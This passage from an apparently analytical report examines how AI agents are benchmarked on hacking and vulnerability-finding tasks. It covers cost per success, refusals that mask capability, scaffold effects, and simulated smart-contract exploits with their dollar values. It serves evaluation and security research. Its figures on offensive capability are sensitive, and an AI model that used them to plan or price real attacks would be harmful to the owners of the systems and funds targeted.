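| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $94.58 | $0.81 | $1.06 | No |

(Each model made 117 attempts, except DeepSeek v4 Pro, which made 114. The $0.80 row is a retrospective cap on the $2.10 run.)

GPT-5.5 dominates the three configurations below it, which all cost more and solved less. DeepSeek v4 Flash with the lower cap dominates GPT-5.6 Terra. Without the two models that mostly refused, the frontier consists of DeepSeek v4 Flash at $0.80, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5.

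Luna is on the frontier only because it costs about a cent and a half less per attempt than GPT-5.5, and its solve rate is nearly 15 percentage points lower. A buyer could send a random 15% of the puzzles to DeepSeek v4 Flash with the $0.80 cap and the rest to GPT-5.5, and solve about 91% for the price of using Luna alone. Even Luna's small saving may not be real, because Kassianik and colleagues reconstructed its cost from token totals, while GPT-5.5's figure seems to include three earlier runs that failed when the account reached its quota. Luna also drops off the frontier if the horizontal axis is cost per success, because GPT-5.5 has both a lower cost per success and a higher solve rate.

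A cascade that uses GPT-5.5 only after DeepSeek v4 Flash fails might do better than a random split. Finding out would require running the cascade, because puzzles that one model fails to solve are probably harder than average for the other.

Each spending cap should be plotted as a separate point, since models differ in how much they gain from a higher cap. Kassianik and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1) when it could spend more than $0.80 per attempt, though this was in a June run, not the July run in the table. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it solved most puzzles for less than $0.80. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained about 10 points, or 12 successes, for another $18.45. That is $1.54 per extra success, more than four times its average cost per success under the lower cap.

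Chance and price changes can both move a frontier. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek v4 Flash at $2.10 was 7.7 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4, so its higher success rate is fairly secure. Its cost advantage is less secure, because with the same token use, a price cut of just over 13% would have made DeepSeek's model cheaper than GPT-5.5 and put it on the frontier.

Points from different studies don't belong on one frontier either. *CT0* (2026) reports earlier runs on 33 *Cybench* puzzles in which GPT-5.5 solved 27 (82%), counting the best of three attempts and with up to $40 per puzzle. GPT-5.5 scored higher in the Kassianik study, on single attempts capped at $2.10. A larger budget can't explain a lower score, so the cause must be the scaffold, the choice of puzzles, refusals or some other difference between the studies. The leading model in the earlier runs solved 28 puzzles, and *CT0*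 concludes that this generous format no longer separates the strongest models. Comparing their costs may still separate them.

### Refusals that look like inability

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success in the table, at 14 cents, but it refused 106 of its 117 attempts. A refusal costs about a cent and ends the attempt, so it adds almost nothing to the total cost. A reader who saw only the cost-performance frontier would take Sol for a very cheap, very weak model, and would take Claude Fable 5, which refused every attempt before using a tool, for one with no ability at all.

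Sol solved all 11 attempts it didn't refuse. Two weeks later, after the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol solved 87.2% of attempts. Kassianik and colleagues warn that the comparison was not controlled, because the date and the provider's systems may also have changed. Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period, which supports the warning. Even so, a rise of nearly 78 points is hard to explain unless refusals were hiding most of Sol's ability.

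The researchers' software detected refusals by searching an agent's messages for phrases expressing apology, inability or policy, and by checking for blocks by the provider's content filter. It ended an attempt at the first match, so an agent that said it couldn't find the flag might count as refusing. GPT-5.5's 110 successes and seven refusals account for all of its 117 attempts. Either it solved every puzzle it didn't refuse, or the software mistook some ordinary failures for refusals.

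Leaving refused attempts out of the success rate may inflate it, because a model may refuse the more dangerous-looking tasks, which may also be the harder ones. It is safer to report two results. One counts refusals as failures and shows what a customer with the same kind of account would get. The other measures ability with the safeguards off, which usually requires the developer's help. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the second kind of result for closed American models, which were tested with their system-level safeguards disabled. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

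### A frontier for real bugs

Unlike *Cybench*, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses real memory errors and similar faults that fuzzing found in open-source projects. In 60 tasks, the agent gets the source code but no description of the bug, and must build an input that crashes the program. In another 56, it gets the crashing input and must repair the code. All models use the same scaffold. The overall score combines both kinds of task, so it only partly measures vulnerability-finding.

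The leaderboard of 5 November 2026 has 48 entries. Only four are on the frontier.

| Entry | Score | Cost per test | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.36% | $0.05 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.25% | $0.13 | $0.17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.98% | $1.34 | $1.72 |
| Wonder | 80.36% | $3.66 | $4.55 |

Wonder costs 73 times as much as MiMo V2.6 Flash and scores 5 points higher. Each additional success therefore costs about $72, compared with an average of 7 cents for MiMo's successes. That could still be well worth the price for a company with a serious bug to find. The difference in cost is too large to be chance, but with 116 tasks, the margin of error on each score is about 8 points, so these results aren't enough to establish that the four entries differ in ability.

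Refusals distort the lower ranks here too, because Vals AI counts them as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36%, but a second entry for the same model, marked "CVP", scored 74.58%. The label probably refers to a programme that gives verified security researchers wider access. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model, came 45th with 41.07%. Its tests averaged only about four minutes, and its low score is more likely due to refusals than to a lack of skill.

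### Government comparisons by cost

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, across 13 benchmarks. By the following May, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro had the advantage. CAISI (2026) compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and token price, and found it cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. (The centre now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

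CAISI averaged costs only over tasks that both models solved, so neither model looks expensive merely for having solved harder tasks. But this leaves out the cost of every failure. On CAISI's own set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, each model solved about 32%, so at least two-thirds of the puzzles were excluded from the price comparison. The cost of failures can be large. In Irregular's network challenge, a successful run cost $7.15, but each success cost $965 once failures were included. Two models could have the same cost on CAISI's measure but very different total costs if one stops early on tasks it fails and the other continues to its limit.

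### When a failed attempt can't be repeated

Cost per success assumes that the agent can try again, but Irregular accepts that some attackers can't. A state-backed group targeting one well-guarded system may alert the defenders if its first attempt fails, and they may then close the route it was using. For that group, the chance of succeeding in the first few attempts matters more than the cost.

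Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *q* of closing the route for good. Even with unlimited money, the chance of ever succeeding is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With Irregular's 4.16% per-attempt success rate and a 10% chance of closure after each failure, the attacker eventually succeeds only 30% of the time. The $965 figure doesn't reflect this, because it comes from a simulated target that never reacts.

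An agent searching source code for bugs works on its own copy of the program, so nobody notices a failure and the next attempt starts from the same place. Cost per success therefore suits vulnerability-finding better than attacks on live networks, even though Irregular uses a network attack as one of its examples when introducing the metric. An attacker's costs may still differ from an evaluator's. Irregular points out that a skilled group could have better tools and pay less per attempt, while a less capable one might be unable to reproduce the evaluator's scaffold and pay more.

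## Separating the model from its scaffold

Each point on a cost-performance frontier represents a model in a particular scaffold. Buyers often care about the model alone, because they plan to run it in their own scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites software-repair leaderboard results in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by nearly 48 percentage points, while papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as advances in models.

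Scaffolds raise some models' scores more than others, so a comparison within one scaffold can rank the models incorrectly.

### How a scaffold comes to fit one model

Developers usually build a scaffold while testing it with one model. They read the failed attempts, fix the causes and test again, so after many rounds the scaffold compensates for that model's habits. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says it spends weeks customising its scaffold to a model's strengths and quirks. This tuning doesn't address failures specific to models the developers never tested.

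Prompt wording is the easiest part of a scaffold to change, and extra advice can make the agent perform worse. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 web-hacking puzzles with hidden flags. The agent solved 70 puzzles in each of two passes with Codex's default prompt, 64 and 58 with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with a second security prompt. Both security prompts also raised the cost of a pass from $27.71 to more than $32.

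Tool calls have to follow an exact format. As the programmer Armin Ronacher explains, the scaffold checks each request to edit a file and returns an error if the format is wrong, and the model usually tries again. Each retry adds another billed turn. Claude Code's edit tool replaces one piece of text with another, whereas Codex applies a patch. Willison (2026) relays Ronacher's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 make mistakes with a third-party edit tool that older Anthropic models use correctly. Ronacher, who is outside Anthropic, suspects that the company trained the newer models on Claude Code's own tools.

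A scaffold's stopping rule can turn a model's mistake in calling a tool into a failed attempt. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three sets of general computer tasks. One scaffold, OpenHands, ends an attempt when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit request with a required part missing. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. Kimi avoided the mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

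Time limits can matter just as much. The PI scaffold sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands in PI, and its best scores on two of the three task sets were in PI. openJiuwen stops a command after five minutes, which keeps an agent from getting stuck on a hung program but would also stop a fuzzer unless the agent ran it in the background.

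A developer may also have trained its model to work with a scaffold that handles old text in a particular way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test on puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise old text. When it enabled both, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out each game again at every move, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens.

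How a scaffold handles earlier text affects cost even if the score stays the same. In tests by Li and colleagues, openJiuwen drew 94–99% of its input tokens from the cache, compared with 49–77% for the other scaffolds. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the list price, the average input token would cost 11–15% of the list price in openJiuwen and 31–56% in the others.

Using the same reasoning-effort setting doesn't remove these differences. Li and colleagues requested high effort in every scaffold, but they warn that the same label may not produce the same amount of thinking in each. Time limits chosen for a fast model at low effort may also cut off a slower model before it finishes.

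### A two-by-two example

Suppose the maker of model 1 built scaffold 1 and the maker of model 2 built scaffold 2. An evaluator tests all four combinations on the same tasks with the same budget.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 45 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 55 |

If each model runs in its maker's own scaffold, model 1 leads by 5 points. If both run in scaffold 1, it leads by 20. If both run in scaffold 2, it trails by 10.

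The interaction is the amount by which a change of scaffold changes the gap between the models:

(60 − 40) − (45 − 55) = 30 points.

It would be zero if the change of scaffold had the same effect on both models.

Averaged over the two scaffolds, model 1 scores 52.5 and model 2 scores 47.5, which is also a lead of 5. This matches the own-scaffold lead only because both scaffolds happen to average 50. In any two-by-two grid, the own-scaffold lead equals the average difference between the models plus the average difference between the scaffolds. If scaffold 1 added 10 more points to both models' scores, the own-scaffold lead would grow to 15, while model 1's average lead would stay at 5. In an own-scaffold comparison, a maker's better scaffold engineering therefore counts toward its model's lead.

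The average depends on which scaffolds the evaluator includes, so it isn't a model's true score either. Adding a third scaffold with the same results as scaffold 1 would raise model 1's average lead from 5 to 10 points.

In a larger grid, each combination has its own interaction term. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, calculate it as

Δ<sub>m,h</sub> = *v*<sub>m,h</sub> − *v*<sub>m,·</sub> − *v*<sub>·,h</sub> + *v*<sub>·,·</sub>

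Here *v*<sub>m,h</sub> is the result for model *m* in scaffold *h*, and a dot in place of *m* or *h* means an average over all models or all scaffolds. For model 1 in scaffold 1, the term is 60 − 52.5 − 50 + 50 = 7.5, so this pair does 7.5 points better than expected from the two averages. They apply the formula to the share of attempts that end normally with something to grade, but it also works for success rates.

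Real results can vary as much as the invented ones. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did on 63 difficult command-line tasks in the study by Li and colleagues. The tasks are general, not security-specific.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
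| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| Each maker's own (Claude Code, Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 |
| Best scaffold for each model | 57.1% | 60.3% | −3.2 |

Each score comes from one run per task, so the margin of error on each lead is about 17 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, but its deficit in PI is unlikely to be. The gap between the models shifts by 38 points from one scaffold to the other, with a margin of about 24. This is good evidence that the models' relative performance depends on the scaffold, but it doesn't establish that their ranking reverses.

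Results from other studies differ on how often rankings change. Zhang and colleagues ran 45 software-repair tasks four times with each combination of model and scaffold. In Codex, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31%, while in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, they solved 32% and 63%. DeepSeek's model stayed between 31% and 36% in all four scaffolds tested, so some models are much less sensitive to the scaffold than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one for reproducing scientific results, though both estimates are very uncertain.

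By contrast, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an evaluation of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which absolute scores shifted but the rank order stayed stable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested customer-service tasks and found that one of four scaffolds was the worst for all three models. These findings may be compatible with evidence that scaffolds can change which model scores higher, because a ranking of many models with very different abilities can stay nearly the same even if closely ranked models swap places. A stable overall ranking is therefore little help to a buyer choosing between two leading models.

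### One model in three scaffolds

Lu and Chen collected their 200 runs by testing four agents on ten *CyberGym* tasks, which involve real flaws in open-source projects. Each agent tried each task once without add-ons and once with each of four add-ons designed to reduce costs. Every run had a two-hour limit and access to the same debugging tools. Three of the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so those three differed only in their scaffolds. The table shows the results without add-ons. In the last column, any crash counts as a success.

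| Scaffold and model | Any crash | Known bug | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 80% | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 50% | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 30% | $49.34 | $9.87 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 80% | 50% | $21.43 | $2.68 |

With the same model, OpenCode crashed all ten programs for less than a fifth of what the Cybench agent spent to crash five. One run on each of ten tasks would be weak evidence alone, because if two scaffolds were equally good, five differences between them would all favour the same one about 6% of the time. But the pattern held with the add-ons too. OpenCode succeeded in all 50 of its runs, while the Cybench agent succeeded in 21 and EnIGMA in 19. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on these ten tasks, though the gap might be smaller on other tasks.

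Lu and Chen suspect that the Cybench agent and EnIGMA lost useful information because they simply cut off old text, but the study can't isolate this cause. In 17 runs with each of these scaffolds, the logs show no sign that the agent ever got a result from testing an input, and all 34 runs failed. OpenCode had no such runs. Malformed tool calls seem to have mattered less than they did for Kimi. Lu and Chen divided the 67 failures by apparent cause, attributing only 3.5 to problems with tool calls and 27 to reasoning about how to trigger the flaw. A scaffold could still contribute to poor reasoning by discarding code the agent needed.

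The Codex row changes the model as well as the scaffold. Lu and Chen chose GPT-5.5 for Codex because, in their experience, it was less likely to refuse these tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems better than GPT-5.5 if we use its score in OpenCode (100% against 80%) and worse if we use its score in the Cybench agent (50% against 80%). To compare the models, an evaluator would need to run GPT-5.5 in OpenCode and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex.

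The cost of a scaffold must include its auxiliary calls, because an add-on can reduce the main model's cost and still raise the total. The add-on Revelio uses a model to list likely flaws before the main agent starts. With Revelio, Codex's main-model cost fell to 61% of the original, but the preparation brought the total to 115%. AgentDiet uses a cheaper model to compress the record. It cut the Cybench agent's main-model cost to 38% of the original, but the total fell only to 57%. Every add-on raised OpenCode's total cost, by 18% to 31%. Both runs succeeded and the add-on reduced the total cost in only 39 of the 160 comparisons between a run with an add-on and one without.

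One run per task can establish little about savings. In a second test, which again ran Codex with GPT-5.5 but on 20 different tasks, every add-on's effect on cost reversed direction.

| Add-on | Change in Codex's cost, first ten tasks | Change, 20 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiet | −26% | +33% |
| CodeGraph | −27% | +26% |
| PAgent | −21% | +41% |
| Revelio | +15% | −2% |

Codex's average cost also tripled, from $2.14 to $6.63 per task. On the same 20 tasks, Lu and Chen's own add-on cut Codex's cost by 18% and OpenCode's by 24% without reducing success. These savings are encouraging but smaller than most of the swings in the table, so repeat runs are needed to confirm them.

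The frontier also depends on what counts as success. If any crash counts, OpenCode without add-ons is both the cheapest and the most successful of the 20 combinations, so the frontier is a single point. If the input must match the known bug, its score falls to 80%. OpenCode with PAgent then scores 100% for $10.97 and becomes a second point. It costs $2.39 more than OpenCode alone and produces two more matches, which a repeat run might not reproduce.

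### Other comparisons on security tasks

Dhakal and colleagues held the model fixed at GPT-5 and ran three coding agents on the XBOW puzzles, with a cap of $0.75 per puzzle.

| Scaffold | Solved in each pass | Solved in either pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70, 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57, 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58, 46 | 65 | $12.00 |

OpenCode, the best scaffold in Lu and Chen's study, did clearly worse than Codex here. Dhakal and colleagues point out that Codex may have an advantage because OpenAI designed it for its own models. They also argue that Codex's extra exploration, which raises its cost, yields extra solutions. That claim looks weaker at similar spending, where most of Codex's single-pass lead disappears. Two passes with OpenCode cost $23.86 and solved 67 puzzles between them, while one pass with Codex cost $27.71 and solved 70.

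Dhakal and colleagues also used plain Codex as a baseline for judging specialised hacking scaffolds. MAPTA's published score with GPT-5 was 76.9%, 9.6 points above plain Codex's average with the same model. PentestGPT V2 was 5.2 points ahead of plain Codex with GPT-5.2. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in plain Codex made a bigger difference, raising the average from 67.3% to 92.3%. Even under a retrospective cap of $0.75, GPT-5.5 solved 86%. The comparisons with specialised scaffolds are rough because they took those scaffolds' scores from other papers and had to repair about 40 of the puzzles before running their own tests.

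Evidence from real code is weaker. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, tested models on 15 known bugs in Fider, an open-source web application, using the scaffold their company, Hacktron, sells. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in Hacktron's scaffold and 49% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46% in Hacktron's scaffold and 43% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 led by 43 points in the common scaffold but by only 6 when each model ran in its maker's own. The scores weight severe bugs more heavily. GPT-5.5 found 11 bugs in Hacktron's scaffold and 7 in Codex, while Opus found 6 in Hacktron's scaffold and 5 in Claude Code, so very few bugs account for either lead. Hacktron also has a commercial interest in the result.

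Scaffolds may do better on real code partly because they make the agent read all of it. PentesterLab (2026) summarises tests on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, while a model running on the tester's own machine found it every time in a simple scaffold that went through the project file by file. The file-by-file review used 120 million tokens, so the comparison wasn't matched on tokens. That review was practical because the tester didn't pay per token.

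Some security comparisons change the model and the scaffold at the same time. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) compares a scaffold called CAI, running a model called alias1, with four rival scaffolds in a hacking contest between agents. The total of CAI's best scores was more than 2.6 times that of the next best agent. That lead could come from the scaffold, the model or how well the two work together, so it only supports a claim about the whole system.

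### Three remedies

The least expensive remedy is to run every model in one simple scaffold, which takes only one set of runs per model. This removes differences in engineering between the makers. The result applies to that scaffold, though, and in the two-by-two example the choice of scaffold decides which model wins. Evaluators can reduce the risk of a biased choice by selecting the scaffold with models that aren't part of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues tried this in *When Agents Fail* by choosing a scaffold from the results of two models and applying it to a third. They picked the best scaffold for two of the three models, and for the other their choice was less than 3 points behind the best on a 100-point scale.

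Evaluators can instead give each model its best scaffold, with equal tuning effort. The results are closer to what a skilled user could achieve, but evaluators need to define "equal effort", for example as the same number of engineer-hours, the same number of variants and the same spending on test runs. A model that already has a mature scaffold still has an advantage, because evaluators can't put the same years of work into scaffolds for the other models.

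Trying many scaffolds inflates the best score. If four scaffolds each had a 50% chance of solving each of 63 tasks, the highest of their four scores would average about 6 percentage points above 50%. As with spending caps, evaluators should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another. They should also check the scaffold for answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions a report that one official scaffold for customer-service tasks contained worked examples that overlapped with the test.

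Tuning is itself a cost. If *T* is the cost of tuning, *n* the number of attempts, *c* the average cost of an attempt and *p* the success rate, the full cost per success is

*T*/(*np*) + *c*/*p*.

Suppose an untuned scaffold succeeds 20% of the time at $2 an attempt, or $10 per success. Engineers spend $20,000 on tuning and raise the success rate to 40% at the same cost per attempt. Each success then costs $5 excluding tuning, but $505 if the tuning is spread over 100 attempts, $10 over 10,000 and $5.50 over 100,000. Tuning makes sense for a company that scans thousands of projects but not for a maintainer who wants one review. Evaluation reports rarely include the figures needed for this calculation. Lu and Chen, for instance, note that their totals cover the selected runs but not development costs.

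A full grid runs every model in every scaffold. Of the three remedies, only this one measures the interaction between model and scaffold, which shows whether a model's lead holds when the scaffold changes. It also costs the most. At the $3,550 per model estimated earlier for AISI's puzzles, testing five models would cost $17,750 in one scaffold and $71,000 in four. Interactions are harder to measure than scores, because the error in an interaction combines the errors of four scores.

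For two models and two scaffolds, the full grid has four combinations, so it costs roughly twice as much as testing each model only in its own scaffold. The extra cost is usually worth paying before claiming that one model is better than the other. With more models, testing each one in a common scaffold and in its maker's own scaffold costs less than the full grid.

Whichever remedy evaluators use, they still have to match spending. On the command-line tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. A $5 cap would probably have lowered the second score much more than the first, so the results of a grid run at one cap may reflect both a scaffold's quality and how many tokens it uses. Plotting success against budget for each cell would separate the two.

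### Is a common scaffold neutral?

OpenAI objects to generic scaffolds because, it says, they remove features its models depend on. The same scaffold may suit one model's training and conflict with another's. Cursor similarly argues that, in coding, models may favour instructions and tools like those they saw in training. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but its experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol supports it, since two settings nearly tripled the score.

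ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports results for both kinds of scaffold on the same puzzle games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table shows scores on the semi-private games and the total cost of each run to the nearest $1,000.

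| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, and the higher score was also cheaper to obtain. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 percentage points when both scaffolds use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, so evaluators can't assume that the effect of reasoning effort in one scaffold holds in another.

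Mixing results from the two scaffolds can seriously distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead on that harness, but by 55 points rather than 92.

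ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its maker's own features. It plans to publish both results with clear labels. The same approach would work for vulnerability-finding. A company that swaps models in and out of its own scaffold needs the result from the shared interface, while a government estimating what a capable attacker could do needs the result with the maker's features.

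A common scaffold can also be less rigid than the Standard harness. Evaluators can fix the starting information, permissions, budget and rule for success, but let each model use its familiar edit format and its maker's method of handling old text. A feature such as an automatic second check of each finding could count as either part of the interface or extra help, so evaluators have to decide which before the runs begin.

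Giving each model a favourable scaffold may also erase a lead. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with that scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If the claim is right, Astra's lead of more than 30 points in the Standard harness becomes a tie near 100%, and only harder tasks or a cost comparison could separate the two models.

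## Reporting searches for unknown bugs

The success rate of a search for unknown bugs in real code can't be calculated, because 40 findings may be nearly all of the bugs or only a small fraction. An evaluator can still plot *F*(*x*), the number of distinct validated findings, against *x*, the cumulative cost of all runs, including those with no findings.

Dividing *x* by *F*(*x*) gives the cost per finding, the counterpart of cost per success. It depends on the code as much as on the agent. If a fraction *d* of the targets contain a bug, the agent finds the bug in a fraction *r* of those, and each run costs *c*, then with one run per target

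cost per finding = *c* / (*dr*).

A search measures only the product *dr*, not *d* and *r* separately. Someone who reports half the usual cost per finding may have a better agent, or may have picked code with twice as many bugs. Comparing two agents therefore requires running both on the same versions of the same programs.

### What counts as a finding

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629. Dividing the same spending by candidates gives a cost per finding about 60 times lower than dividing it by patches.

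The confirmed count is the most useful of these, but it is on the high side because it includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that maintainers decline to fix. The patch count is an underestimate because repairs take months. Readers can't apply the 94% confirmation rate to the unreviewed candidates, since Anthropic prioritizes those that look most severe. A curve of confirmed findings should show candidates awaiting review separately, or its latest part will look too flat.

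A Mythos scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to SC Media, the curl team took a few hours to reduce the list to one low-severity vulnerability. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The rate fell as the company taught the model about the environment it was searching. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues found no false positives in the video library FFmpeg, where a sanitizer crash confirmed each memory error.

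Duplicates can inflate a count even within one campaign. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes three runs of a simple scanner on the same 50,000 lines of Java. The runs returned 139 findings in total, but only about 35 were distinct. Two reports describe the same bug if a single fix resolves both, as with crashing inputs in fuzzing.

The severity rule can change the size of a model's lead. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. In the top tier, where the attacker takes full control of the program, Mythos Preview had ten and the others had none. The comparison matches targets and number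 of runs but not cost, which Carlini and colleagues don't report.

### The winning run and the campaign

Anthropic's OpenBSD search, described earlier, cost just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, although the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Someone looking for that particular flaw would have had to pay for runs until one of them found it. If any bug would do, the total can be divided by the number of findings. This gives at most $330 to $550 per finding, if "several dozen" other findings means between 36 and 60.

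A repeat of the campaign might not find the flaw again. Because the runs covered different files, perhaps only a few had a realistic chance of finding it. If only one run covered the right file, and that run had a 50% chance of noticing the flaw, a repeat $20,000 campaign would miss it half the time.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues provide a better-documented example, a search for flaws in smart contracts. These programs hold and move money on a blockchain, so a flaw in one can have a direct cash value. In October 2025 the researchers ran GPT-5 once, in simulation, against each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts. A finding counted only if running the agent's script increased the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. The search cost $3,476 and found two exploitable flaws.

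| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost per contract searched | $1.22 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average value of an exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

Examining a contract cost $1.22, while finding a vulnerability cost $1,738. Quoting the lower figure as the cost of finding a vulnerability understates it by a factor of more than 1,400.

However, two findings are too few to estimate the higher figure reliably. Allowing only for chance, they are consistent with a long-run cost of about $480 to $14,000 per vulnerability. The profit also depended on one exploit, which supplied about $2,500 of the $3,694 total revenue. Without it, the search would have lost nearly $2,300. The same flaw would have been worth almost $19,000 at its peak in June.

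The choice of targets also shaped the result. Xiao and colleagues started with 9.4 million contracts and kept those that followed a common token standard, had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. They call their cost a rough upper bound because an attacker could filter out more of the unexploitable contracts. Better filtering would lower the cost, but such a small sample can't establish an upper bound. The search also doesn't show how good the agent is, because GPT-5 found about 70% of the exploitable contracts if one in 1,000 was exploitable, but 7% if one in 100 was.

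### Weighting findings by value

Counting bugs gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. BountyBench avoids this by valuing each flaw at the bounty a company paid the person who originally reported it. In its first results, from 2025, Claude Code, Codex and a custom agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet each detected 5% of the flaws when allowed up to three attempts, but the bounties for what they found came to $1,350, $2,400 and $1,025 respectively.

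The benchmark has 40 flaws, so 5% is two, and Codex's lead could come from a single bug with a large bounty. Bounties depend on both how dangerous a flaw is and how much a company is willing to pay, and many open-source projects pay nothing.

Findings in smart contracts can be valued in actual money, but a few large ones make up most of the total. In a separate test by Xiao and colleagues, on contracts that real attackers had robbed, two flaws accounted for 92% of the value the models could steal. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 contracts and took $3.7 million, of which $3.5 million came from one of those flaws. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw but took only $1.12 million, because it didn't drain other pools of money with the same weakness. The dollar figure shows a difference in skill that a count would miss, but a model's ranking may depend on one contract. Readers can see when this has happened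 if the report gives the count, the total value and the share from the largest finding.

### The cost of checking reports

In many searches, checking the results costs more than producing them. Contrast Security, which sells software that monitors running applications, ran a simple scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 1.8 million lines of its code. The scan cost $315 in tokens and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast estimated that an engineer paid $72 an hour would need half an hour to check each finding, so checking them all would cost about $128,000.

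The estimate assumes that someone checks every finding. Checking only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high severity would cost $36,000, but Contrast found the ratings inconsistent. Contrast also has a commercial reason to make scanning look expensive. If its estimate were ten times too high, checking would still cost 40 times as much as the tokens.

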